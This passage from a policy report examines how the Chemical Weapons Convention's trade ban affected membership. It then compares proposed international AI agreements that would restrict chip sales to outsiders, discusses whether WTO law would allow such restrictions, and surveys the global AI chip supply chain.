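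Membership rose much more between 2002 and 2006, when 36 countries joined although the trade rules had not become stricter. In October 2003, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments, adopted an action plan to bring in the remaining states. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025), officials keep in touch with non-members' embassies, invite their diplomats to meetings as observers and help governments with their domestic procedures. Member governments and regional organisations also press non-members to join. The plan does not explain all the growth, since Afghanistan and Andorra joined earlier in 2003.

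Many of the later members were small or poor countries with little chemical industry, such as Antigua and Barbuda, which joined in 2005. The ban had almost no effect on such countries, because they could still buy Schedule 3 chemicals and packaged consumer goods. Joining required little of them, since they had few factories to declare or inspect. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons threats, members can expect emergency aid if someone attacks them with chemical weapons, as well as technical information and fewer restrictions on their chemical trade. When a government has so little to gain or lose, a visit from a diplomat may be enough to get the treaty onto parliament's agenda.

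Palestine probably joined the Convention to help establish itself as a state, not because of the trade ban. Arms Control Law's *Palestine's withdrawal of its instrument of accession to the CWC (Part 2)* (2018) reports that Palestine submitted its accession in December 2017, withdrew it ten days later and had by then joined more than 50 other international agreements since becoming a UN observer state in 2012. It has since become the Convention's 193rd member.

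A comparison with other weapons treaties also leaves the ban's effect uncertain. When Angola became the 192nd state to join the Convention in 2015, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 191 members and the Biological Weapons Convention had 173, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The biological treaty is two decades older but had fewer members, possibly because it does not forbid trade with non-parties. But it also lacks an organisation like the OPCW, which has hundreds of staff and a campaign to recruit members. The nuclear treaty has no general ban on trade with non-parties, yet it had only one fewer member than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

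### States that had chemical weapons

Some states that had chemical weapons still joined the Convention. India declared 1,044 tonnes of its most dangerous agents and South Korea declared 605 tonnes, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Both had ratified the Convention by the time it took effect and had destroyed these stocks by 2009. They also had large civilian chemical industries, so trade may have been one of their reasons for joining. For Libya, Iraq and Syria, which joined later, security mattered far more than trade.

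Libya joined in January 2004, a few weeks after Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. The government had negotiated this secretly with the United States and Britain, which had led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Libya also wanted to end American sanctions, which covered far more than chemicals. Economic pressure may therefore have influenced Libya's decision, but the treaty's own trade ban was at most a small part of that pressure.

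Joining did not guarantee Libya access to the chemicals that the ban withheld. Reinsch had told the Senate in 1997 that the United States would not have to relax its export controls on Iran or Libya even if they ratified. It would also keep working with the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate controls on chemicals and equipment that could help a weapons programme. A trade ban gives a government a reason to join only if membership restores the lost trade, which it won't do if suppliers distrust that government too much to sell to it even as a member.

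Libya's first declaration was also incomplete. In 2004, Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of its most dangerous agents. New authorities declared more in November 2011, just after Gaddafi's fall, and again in February 2012, bringing the total to 26.3 tonnes. Libya had therefore been a member with an undeclared stock for more than seven years.

Iraq joined in 2009, six years after the invasion that removed Saddam Hussein. Saddam's government had used chemical weapons against Iran and Kurdish civilians, and the new government had strong political reasons to break with that record. When it joined, Iraq had only the remains of its old arsenal, and nobody knew exactly how much was left. The OPCW announced in March 2018 that Iraq had finished destroying these remains. The change of government explains Iraq's decision to join much better than the ban on Schedule 2 trade, which had applied to Iraq for almost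 nine years by then.

Syria gives the clearest evidence that the ban was too weak to persuade a state that valued chemical weapons to join. It stayed out of the convention for more than 13 years after the ban began. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria agreed to join within weeks. It did so under Russian and American pressure, to avert the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

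Supporters of the ban had also hoped that it would deprive weapons programmes of ingredients even if it did not persuade governments to join. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that the penalties due in 2000 would cut off "aspiring proliferators" from commercial chemicals with military uses. In 2013, Syria declared 1,308 tonnes of chemicals. Its programme had clearly survived the ban, but the figure does not show whether the ban slowed it, because some of the chemicals may have dated from before the ban.

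Syria's declared stockpile was gone within a few years, a real gain, but the government had not declared everything and kept using chemical weapons. According to NTI, the Executive Council condemned Syria's possession and use of them in July 2020. In April 2021, the members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The Arms Control Association says the OPCW can also restrict a member's trade rights, but NTI does not list this among the penalties. Syria had escaped the automatic ban on trade with non-parties by joining the treaty, and violating the treaty did not bring it back under that ban.

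Syria, like Iraq, cooperated fully only after a change of government. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites remained in the country. The new government promised to cooperate. In November 2025 and January 2026, OPCW teams working with Syrian officials visited eight sites that the old government had never declared and took 15 samples from three of them. The OPCW reports that a sample from an earlier visit to one of these sites tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. New information also supported its conclusion that Assad's government had concealed the extent of its programme. In July 2026, the members restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances".

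### The four states still outside

NTI still listed Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as non-parties in April 2026. They have very different reasons for staying out.

Israel signed the Convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. Its governments have tied ratification to the security of a region in which several hostile states had chemical weapons. Inspections may be another concern, because any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and Israel has a nuclear programme that it neither confirms nor denies. Kathleen Bailey, an American weapons laboratory researcher who testified against the treaty in 1997, described a trial inspection of a rocket propellant plant in which samples taken outside the building revealed classified information about the propellant and how the plant made it. Israel could fear similar disclosures at its nuclear sites.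 Even so, six Israeli representatives attended the OPCW members' conference in November 2024 as observers, and Israel's ambassador to the Netherlands made a statement.

The trade ban does hurt Israel economically. Israeli companies can trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other non-parties, and of these only Egypt and Taiwan have large chemical industries.

American estimates put at most 0.4 per cent of the US chemical industry's exports at risk in 1997. If the same share applied to Israel, its industry would lose up to about $4 million in sales for every $1 billion it exported. The true share could be different, because a small country's exports may depend heavily on one or two companies. A maker of flame retardants, some of which are on Schedule 2, could lose much of its business even if the industry's total sales barely fell. Israel has accepted any such loss since 2000 without ratifying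 the Convention.

Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s. It has linked its refusal to sign the Convention to Israel's refusal to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the New Statesman. Egypt is thus withholding its signature to win a concession from Israel. The trade ban raises the economic cost of waiting, but regaining access to a few chemicals is a poor substitute for a change in Israel's nuclear policy. Egypt's absence in turn gives Israel another reason not to ratify.

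North Korea did not formally respond to any of the OPCW's attempts at contact in the year to August 2025. Other governments believe it has a large chemical arsenal. It is under UN and national sanctions that restrict far more of its trade than the Convention does. Joining the Convention would restore little of that trade while those sanctions remained, as was the case for Libya before 2004.

South Sudan is the only one of the four that does not appear to have a military or diplomatic reason to stay out. It became independent in 2011 and has since been through a civil war. The OPCW announced in December 2017 that South Sudan would join, according to a reference in Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. The country has sent representatives to OPCW meetings but has not completed its accession. It has so little chemical industry that the trade ban gives it little reason to hurry, and its government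 has more urgent problems.

### Taiwan

Taiwan cannot join the Convention, just as it could not join the Montreal Protocol, but members must still treat it as a non-party. The ban on Schedule 2 trade therefore imposes a cost on Taiwanese companies that their government has no way to remove. In August 2002, Taiwan stated that it had fully complied with the Convention, according to Surf Wiki, but this did not give it a member's trade rights. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Convention has no exemption for non-parties that follow its rules.

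Taiwanese manufacturers can make Schedule 2 chemicals at home, redesign their products to avoid them or use mixtures weak enough to fall outside the ban. They could also put a plant in a member country and make the finished product there. Even the certificates for Schedule 3 imports may be awkward to arrange if the exporting country does not recognise Taiwan's government.

Taiwan's statement also weakens some of the evidence for the effect of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which may have influenced Taiwan less than it first appears. Taiwan followed that treaty's limits, plausibly because it hoped to keep its trade. But it said that it also complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though compliance could not lift that treaty's trade ban. Taiwan may follow international rules partly to show that it is a responsible government, or to reassure trading partners who could impose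 their own controls.

### Members that do not carry out the treaty

Some members that intended to stay in the Convention have also broken its rules. Those that joined at the start had to destroy all their chemical weapons by April 2012 at the latest, after a five-year extension, but the United States and Russia missed this deadline. In *Train Wreck*, Koplow (2012) argued that both countries were violating the treaty. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of 40,000 tonnes in September 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. Because both countries were members, the ban on trade with non-parties never applied to trade with them.

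A more common failure is that a government joins but does not pass the laws needed to carry out the treaty. According to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), 128 of the 193 members had all the basic laws that the OPCW looks for on 31 July 2024, 36 had some and 29 had none. All but one member had named a national authority, the office responsible for the treaty.

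Some members have not written the Convention's trade ban into national law. The OPCW found that 138 members fully prohibited the dealings in scheduled chemicals that the Convention forbids, including Schedule 2 trade with non-parties and Schedule 3 exports without proper assurances. Another 12 prohibited them in part, and 43 had no such prohibition. In those 43 countries, a trader who sold a drum of thiodiglycol to a non-party might not be breaking any national law, even though the government had promised other members to prevent the sale.

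The number of members with full laws on reporting transfers rose by two for each schedule in the year to July 2024, to 135 for Schedule 1, 132 for Schedule 2 and 133 for Schedule 3. At that pace, every member would have them in about 30 years.

Many of the members without laws are small or poor countries, including the Bahamas, Chad and Haiti, and most of them probably handle few scheduled chemicals. A smuggler could still use one of them to buy chemicals lawfully from another member and ship them on to a country outside the convention. Eritrea, which joined two months before the Schedule 2 ban began, had named a national authority by 2024 but had taken none of the other measures on the OPCW's list.

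## Which proposed AI agreements would cut off outsiders, and would trade law allow it?

The main proposals would all restrict sales of AI chips to outsiders, but they differ over cloud services, imports and the use of force. World trade law normally forbids such restrictions, with exceptions for health, safety and national security. Those exceptions would probably cover a ban on selling chips to a hostile state, but probably not a ban on importing everything made with an outsider's AI.

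### What outsiders would lose

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, had the widest import ban. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Members would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips, AI models and AI products to those countries.

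Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If a country's regulator does not, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

In the strictest version of the scheme, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each would rather leave the trouble and expense to others, but under this version a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing the penalty. Trager and colleagues concede that the requirement could also make the scheme fragile, because if one large market left, other members might drop the requirement.

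Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower ban called the Secure Chips Agreement. Members could export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safety rules. The ban would cover only about one in 400,000 computer chips. It would be the last of four steps, after a registry of chips, audits of the companies that handle them, and security features built into the chips.

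Belfield's proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which makes exports of nuclear material depend on international inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still uses the proposal as its example of a worldwide AI treaty with its own inspectors.

The most severe proposal is the full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspections of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s.

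Under this draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but officials would by default refuse sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Even a member could buy the equipment only if the United States and China both agreed, because a country might otherwise join, build a chip factory and leave.

Outsiders would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with 28-nanometre or finer processes. That includes many chips used in ordinary electronics, so the draft could affect far more of an outsider's economy than Belfield's proposal would.

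The draft does not ban cloud services, so outsiders could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would check for prohibited training. Notes on the *If Anyone Builds It* website about a version of the draft mention bans on cloud rental and model access as possible further steps. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal published by the Institute for Law & AI, would apply export controls on hardware and cloud computing to states that did not comply.

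Scher and colleagues also propose measures that go well beyond trade. Given credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence or was about to, members could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These would be last resorts, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. According to the notes to the draft, one reason to join is that members could own chips without provoking such a response. For a government that feared an attack, this could matter much more than access to imported chips.

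### Why governments might join

Belfield expects chip-producing countries to take part because they would not want an unregulated "compute haven", like a tax haven, to endanger them and undercut their companies. Other countries would join to keep buying chips. The international agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. *Chips for Peace* also includes a promise to share benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.

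Trager and colleagues' proposal relies more on access to markets. A country that sells AI products would want certification if most large markets required it. Poorer countries could avoid the cost of building a large regulator by asking the international organisation to monitor their companies.

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger of superintelligence. Access to AI infrastructure would be an added benefit, and economic sanctions could be used if necessary. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds practical inducements. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. Outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services.

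These inducements work only if a country can gain access by changing its conduct. Trager and colleagues expect that certification would probably be necessary for buying sensitive technology but not sufficient, because exporters would also consider other factors. A certified country could still be refused chips for political reasons, just as Libya could not count on unrestricted chemical trade after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft offers China a better prospect of access, because its presumption in favour of chip sales between members would conflict with American controls on sales to China.

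A club of allies would have the opposite problem, because good AI regulation alone would not earn a country membership. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described a club that would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates because they are less aligned with American interests. In 2025, it recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", which would at least give such countries something to bargain for.

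Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, shows how Washington has been choosing partners. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore was its only Southeast Asian signatory, although Malaysia was investing in chips and data centres. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, compared with the Biden administration's approach, the partnership selects members more for what they can contribute and focuses less on restricting access to advanced AI. It is not an agreement to limit AI, so it gives countries outside it little reason to accept limits.

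### How the proposals compare with Montreal

The Montreal Protocol combined its trade ban with funding, extra time for developing countries, an exemption for non-parties that complied and a minimum participation rule. The AI proposals include only some of these measures.

| | Montreal Protocol | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade denied to outsiders | Listed chemicals and some products | Chips, models and AI products; sales of goods made with their AI | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other advanced chips without permission |
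| Time to adjust | Ten extra years for developing countries | Some lead time before members must enforce the bans | Ban comes last of four steps | 120 days to register chips and move them to declared sites |
| Money and help | Multilateral Fund | Help with monitoring; shared technology | Research and shared benefits through the agency | US and China initially pay the regular budget |
| Outsiders that comply | Exempt if the parties accept their data | Can be certified | Can buy chips after signing a verifiable commitment | No general exemption; special arrangement suggested for Taiwan |
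| Participation needed to start | Eleven states with two-thirds of consumption | A small group could begin | No set number; relies on the main chip-producing states | Relies on the United States and China |

The MIRI draft's provisions on governance and chips do not create a fund for the aid that the MIRI team later proposed. This could be a serious weakness, since India and China refused to join the Montreal Protocol without financial help. Most members of the MIRI coalition would pay nothing towards its regular budget, but that exemption would not compensate a country for giving up an AI industry.

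None of the three sets a formal participation threshold. A threshold for a chip ban should depend on how much of the chip supply members control rather than how many members there are, because countries that make no chips can't cut off the supply. Belfield names five producers whose participation would be enough: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Taiwan's place on that list creates a problem for any agreement that includes China, which does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. But if Taiwan counted as an ordinary outsider under the MIRI draft, members would normally refuse to sell it the equipment TSMC needs.

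Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the AI agreement and accept inspections without signing it. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The AI agreement's trade rules would need to exempt non-parties that comply, as the Montreal Protocol's did.

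### Would control of chips last?

The proposals assume that a few countries will keep controlling something outsiders need. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, disputes this. Smugglers already get around American controls on chip sales to China, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model despite limited access to American chips. Smaller models are also becoming more useful, so a country may benefit greatly from AI without the most advanced system.

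The smuggling objection has become stronger since 2024, when Belfield wrote that most assessments found little diversion. A year later, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. If China joined, however, its companies could buy chips openly, and the largest market for smuggled chips would shrink. The remaining outsiders would have less money and fewer intermediaries than China, although a small country might not need many smuggled chips.

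Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because a ban on selling new chips would not stop an outsider from running them on chips it already has. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. By their calculation, sixteen H100s would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After three years at that rate of progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days (730 ÷ 27).

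The MIRI Technical Governance Team would restrict the research itself, and would also forbid people and companies from member countries to help with prohibited research elsewhere. The team concedes that progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. Belfield mainly argues that a country cannot remain competitive by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date quickly. This argument is good if the country has to keep up with an advancing frontier, but much weaker if the members have agreed to stop advancing it.

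Chatham House recommends adding limits on large training runs, cloud computing and access to models, because getting around all of these at once would be harder. It also warns that American policy has been too erratic for other countries to rely on. President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's global chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, while Congress tried to tighten them. A treaty could make policy steadier, but the MIRI draft lets any member leave with 12 months' notice if it gives up or disables its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

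### Who would make the rules?

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China most of the power. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. The Council could amend the treaty for everyone, while other treaty members could only make recommendations. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, an amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, and developing countries share control of the Multilateral Fund.

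Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a medium-sized model for a week on slightly more than sixteen H100s. It would have to give the coalition's staff access to its code and data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The coalition could exempt medical research and other safe uses, but the Council's two members could veto the exemption. A government that supports limits on dangerous AI might still refuse to give two foreign powers this much control over its scientists.

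Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement could work without the United States and China, and that a small council could respond more quickly as AI changed. The Council could admit more members and invite other governments to its discussions, and all members of the agreement could attend a review conference every three years. Other governments could therefore express their views, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them.

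The NPT also treats its members unequally, allowing five of them to keep nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has still joined, so unequal rules do not necessarily prevent wide membership. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Such exceptions would be more dangerous in an agreement meant to stop any country from building superintelligence.

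Belfield acknowledges that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent a similar division. Belfield replies that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that under the Secure Chips Agreement countries would at least know how to regain access. This is a fair point if inspectors judge all applicants by the same standard, but it is less persuasive if the agency consists only of American allies, as Belfield thinks likely.

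Trager and colleagues recommend a governing board that includes independent experts and countries with and without advanced AI industries, but they recognise that powerful countries may stay out if they have too little influence. One compromise is the IAEA's, which guarantees board seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A broader board could also help if an outsider challenged the trade ban at the WTO, because the ban would look less like a few rich countries protecting their own companies.

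### What trade law says about the two treaties

The WTO's main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's product must give the same advantage to that product from every other WTO member. Article XI prohibits most bans on imports and exports, and Article XIII requires any permitted restriction to apply equally to all countries. These rules protect only WTO members, so North Korea and Iran could not use them to challenge a ban.

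A non-party trade ban appears to break all three rules. If a party to the Montreal Protocol buys refrigerant from a WTO member that has joined the Protocol but refuses the same refrigerant from one that has not, it has banned an import and treated identical products differently because of their origin. The ban is lawful only if an exception covers it.

One of the general exceptions in Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", and another allows measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if a country also restricts its own production or consumption. In either case, the measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or serve as disguised protection for domestic companies.

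The OECD lists several reasons why the Montreal Protocol might pass these tests. Ozone can count as an exhaustible resource, its loss harms human health, and the parties restrict their own use of the chemicals. The parties also based the controls on international scientific assessments and combined the trade ban with other measures. The exemption for outsiders that comply is especially helpful, because it makes the ban depend on a country's conduct as well as its membership.

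A WTO dispute over American shrimp imports supports this last argument. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because Washington expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The Appellate Body upheld a revised version in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept equally effective alternatives and made serious efforts to negotiate.

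No country has tested the Montreal ban in this way. The OECD attributes this mainly to politics, since few governments wanted to attack a treaty that many others had signed. By 1997 few countries remained outside the treaty, and those that followed its rules anyway could avoid the ban. Countries that had joined the Protocol but not its later amendments could have complained about the ban on trade in the newer chemicals, but they had already accepted the treaty's general approach.

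It was also somewhat unclear whether a dispute between parties belonged at the WTO or under the procedures in the Protocol's parent treaty. In 1996 a WTO committee recommended that parties to an environmental agreement try the agreement's own procedures first. Mexico objected that this could not limit a country's right to bring a case to the WTO. A complete outsider would not have been bound by the Protocol's procedures.

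The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade ban is harder to defend in one respect, because it has no exemption for outsiders that comply with the Convention's rules. Israel, Egypt and Taiwan all belong to the WTO and could challenge the ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, though none has done so. Taiwan would have the strongest complaint of discrimination, since it cannot join the Convention. Members could reply that the ban protects human life and national security. They could also cite UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires all countries to control exports of materials for chemical weapons.

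### Could members refuse to sell chips?

Trager and colleagues conclude that trade restrictions on AI products and components are, on their face, compatible with trade law. But countries defending a ban under an AI agreement could not easily use the exception for natural resources. They would have to show that the ban was necessary to protect life. A WTO panel, the group of experts that first hears a dispute, would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the ban contributes to it and how severely it restricts trade. It would also consider whether a less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same result.

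An outsider could propose such an alternative, for example by offering to place imported chips in inspected data centres, use them only for medical research and provide end-use certificates. If members refused to sell to it merely because it had not signed the treaty, they would struggle to explain why the refusal was necessary. A ban would be easier to defend if it exempted outsiders that accepted inspections, or if it covered only the most advanced AI chips. Restrictions on all chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes would be much harder to justify.

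Members could also use the GATT's security exception, Article XXI. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, such as when the action concerns trade that supplies a military establishment, or during war or another emergency in international relations. A separate clause covers action to meet obligations under the UN Charter.

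For decades, governments disagreed over whether a country could decide for itself that the exception applied. A WTO panel addressed the question in April 2019, when it ruled for Russia in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It found that a panel could decide whether an emergency existed, while the country had wide discretion over which measures to take. An emergency could include armed conflict or a serious crisis between states, but not ordinary political or economic differences.

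A 2020 panel ruling showed that this discretion has limits. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and prevented a Qatari broadcaster from enforcing its rights in Saudi courts. The panel accepted this as a security measure, but it saw no plausible connection between Saudi security and the government's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcasts.

The United States lost several WTO cases in December 2022, when panels rejected its security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for a rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The steel panels held that an emergency had to be comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that a worldwide surplus of steel did not qualify.

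The United States maintains that each country judges its own security needs and that WTO panels have no authority to review that judgment. In January 2023 it appealed the rulings to the Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. When China challenged US chip export controls in December 2022, the United States also argued that national security was not a suitable subject for a WTO dispute. An American government that supported an AI agreement would therefore be unlikely to let a WTO ruling stop it from withholding chips.

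Other members might take the rulings more seriously. The European Union, for example, has argued that panels can review security claims. Under the 2019 test, it could probably defend a ban on chips for a hostile government that was using a stolen model to attack European computer networks, or on chips destined for that government's armed forces. The EU would find it harder to claim an emergency with a friendly country that had merely not ratified the treaty. A binding Security Council resolution requiring the ban would help in both cases, because members could then rely on their obligations under the UN Charter.

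### Imports, cloud services and model access

Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on goods made with an outsider's AI would be the hardest to defend. Customs officers would have to admit a car part designed with a certified country's model but refuse an identical part designed with an uncertified country's model. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar ban on electronics cleaned with CFCs as impractical. An outsider could argue that a ban nobody can enforce contributes little to safety.

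Members would have a stronger legal case if they required imported AI products themselves to pass safety tests. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade allows safety rules that are no more restrictive than necessary, and encourages countries to base them on international standards. An international AI organisation could write those standards and apply them to products from both members and outsiders.

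If trade law treats cloud computing and model access as services, they come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Trager and colleagues note that how trade law applies to AI is debatable, but earlier WTO rulings have applied existing commitments to new technologies. GATS has exceptions for life, health and security similar to those in the GATT, but it lacks the GATT's exception for natural resources.

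GATS gives members more freedom to block sales of services abroad than to block purchases from abroad. It has no general counterpart to the GATT's prohibition on export bans, and its equal-treatment rule protects foreign services and their suppliers, not foreign customers. The United States might therefore not break GATS by ordering an American cloud company to close an outsider's account. If so, members would need an exception to cut off chip exports, but not to cut off cloud services or model access.

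A refusal to buy an outsider's AI services would be easier to challenge. If members allowed their companies to use similar services from other countries, the outsider could complain of unequal treatment. It could also cite any promise members had made to open their markets for computer services. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the Appellate Body ruled that a complete ban on a service supplied from abroad amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American promise of market access. Members would then have to justify their ban on safety or security grounds.

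Members of an AI agreement could avoid much of this uncertainty by getting a waiver from the WTO, which suspends some of its rules for a particular purpose. In 2003 the WTO waived the relevant GATT rules for participants in the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants. A waiver can be approved by three-quarters of WTO members, but they normally decide by consensus. A WTO member outside the AI agreement could therefore try to block the waiver before the ban began.

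## How much would outsiders lose without imported AI chips?

If China joined an AI agreement, a ban on chip sales would leave outsiders with almost no new AI chips except smuggled ones. If China stayed out, it would lose less from the ban, because the United States already withholds its best chips and the Chinese government turns away many of the others. In both cases the loss would start small and grow, since outsiders could keep using the chips they already had.

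### Who makes AI chips

Making an AI chip involves design, lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging, and one or two countries dominate each step. The United States has 85 per cent of the market for chip designs and design software, and China has 5 per cent, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Nvidia, the largest American designer, accounts for about half of the AI chips installed worldwide and up to two-thirds of their computing power, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026).

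A lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so more transistors fit on each chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the shortest wavelength in use. A factory without EUV machines can get fairly fine lines from an older machine by exposing each wafer several times, but this is slower, costs more and risks more defects.

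TSMC's factories in Taiwan make almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC also packages many of the best chips, which means joining the processor and the memory with thousands of fine wires. *AI Chip Components*, a database from the American research group Epoch AI, treats TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging and HBM as the three critical supplies.

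Because every chip has to go through all these steps, one country can hold up production in another. The Netherlands alone could deny outsiders EUV machines. American export controls cover chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so the United States can restrict what TSMC sells. The five producers that Belfield names (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) could therefore stop selling the best chips and keep most outsiders from making their own. China is the exception, because it already has its own designers, factories and memory makers.

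### Where the computing power is

Analysts compare countries' AI computing power by converting the speed of each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, which first shipped in 2022. Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

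Individual data centres differ just as much. Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times as many.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will supply less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even though it assumed that Huawei would make more chips, two million in 2026 and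 four million in 2027.

The speed gap comes largely from lithography. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's newest processors, has no EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei's most powerful chip does roughly half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together, 384 in its current system and up to 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

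Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows that a shortage of memory, not processors, limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. SMIC could make more processors for Huawei than it does now, and could make tens of millions a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
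| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese companies can make | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

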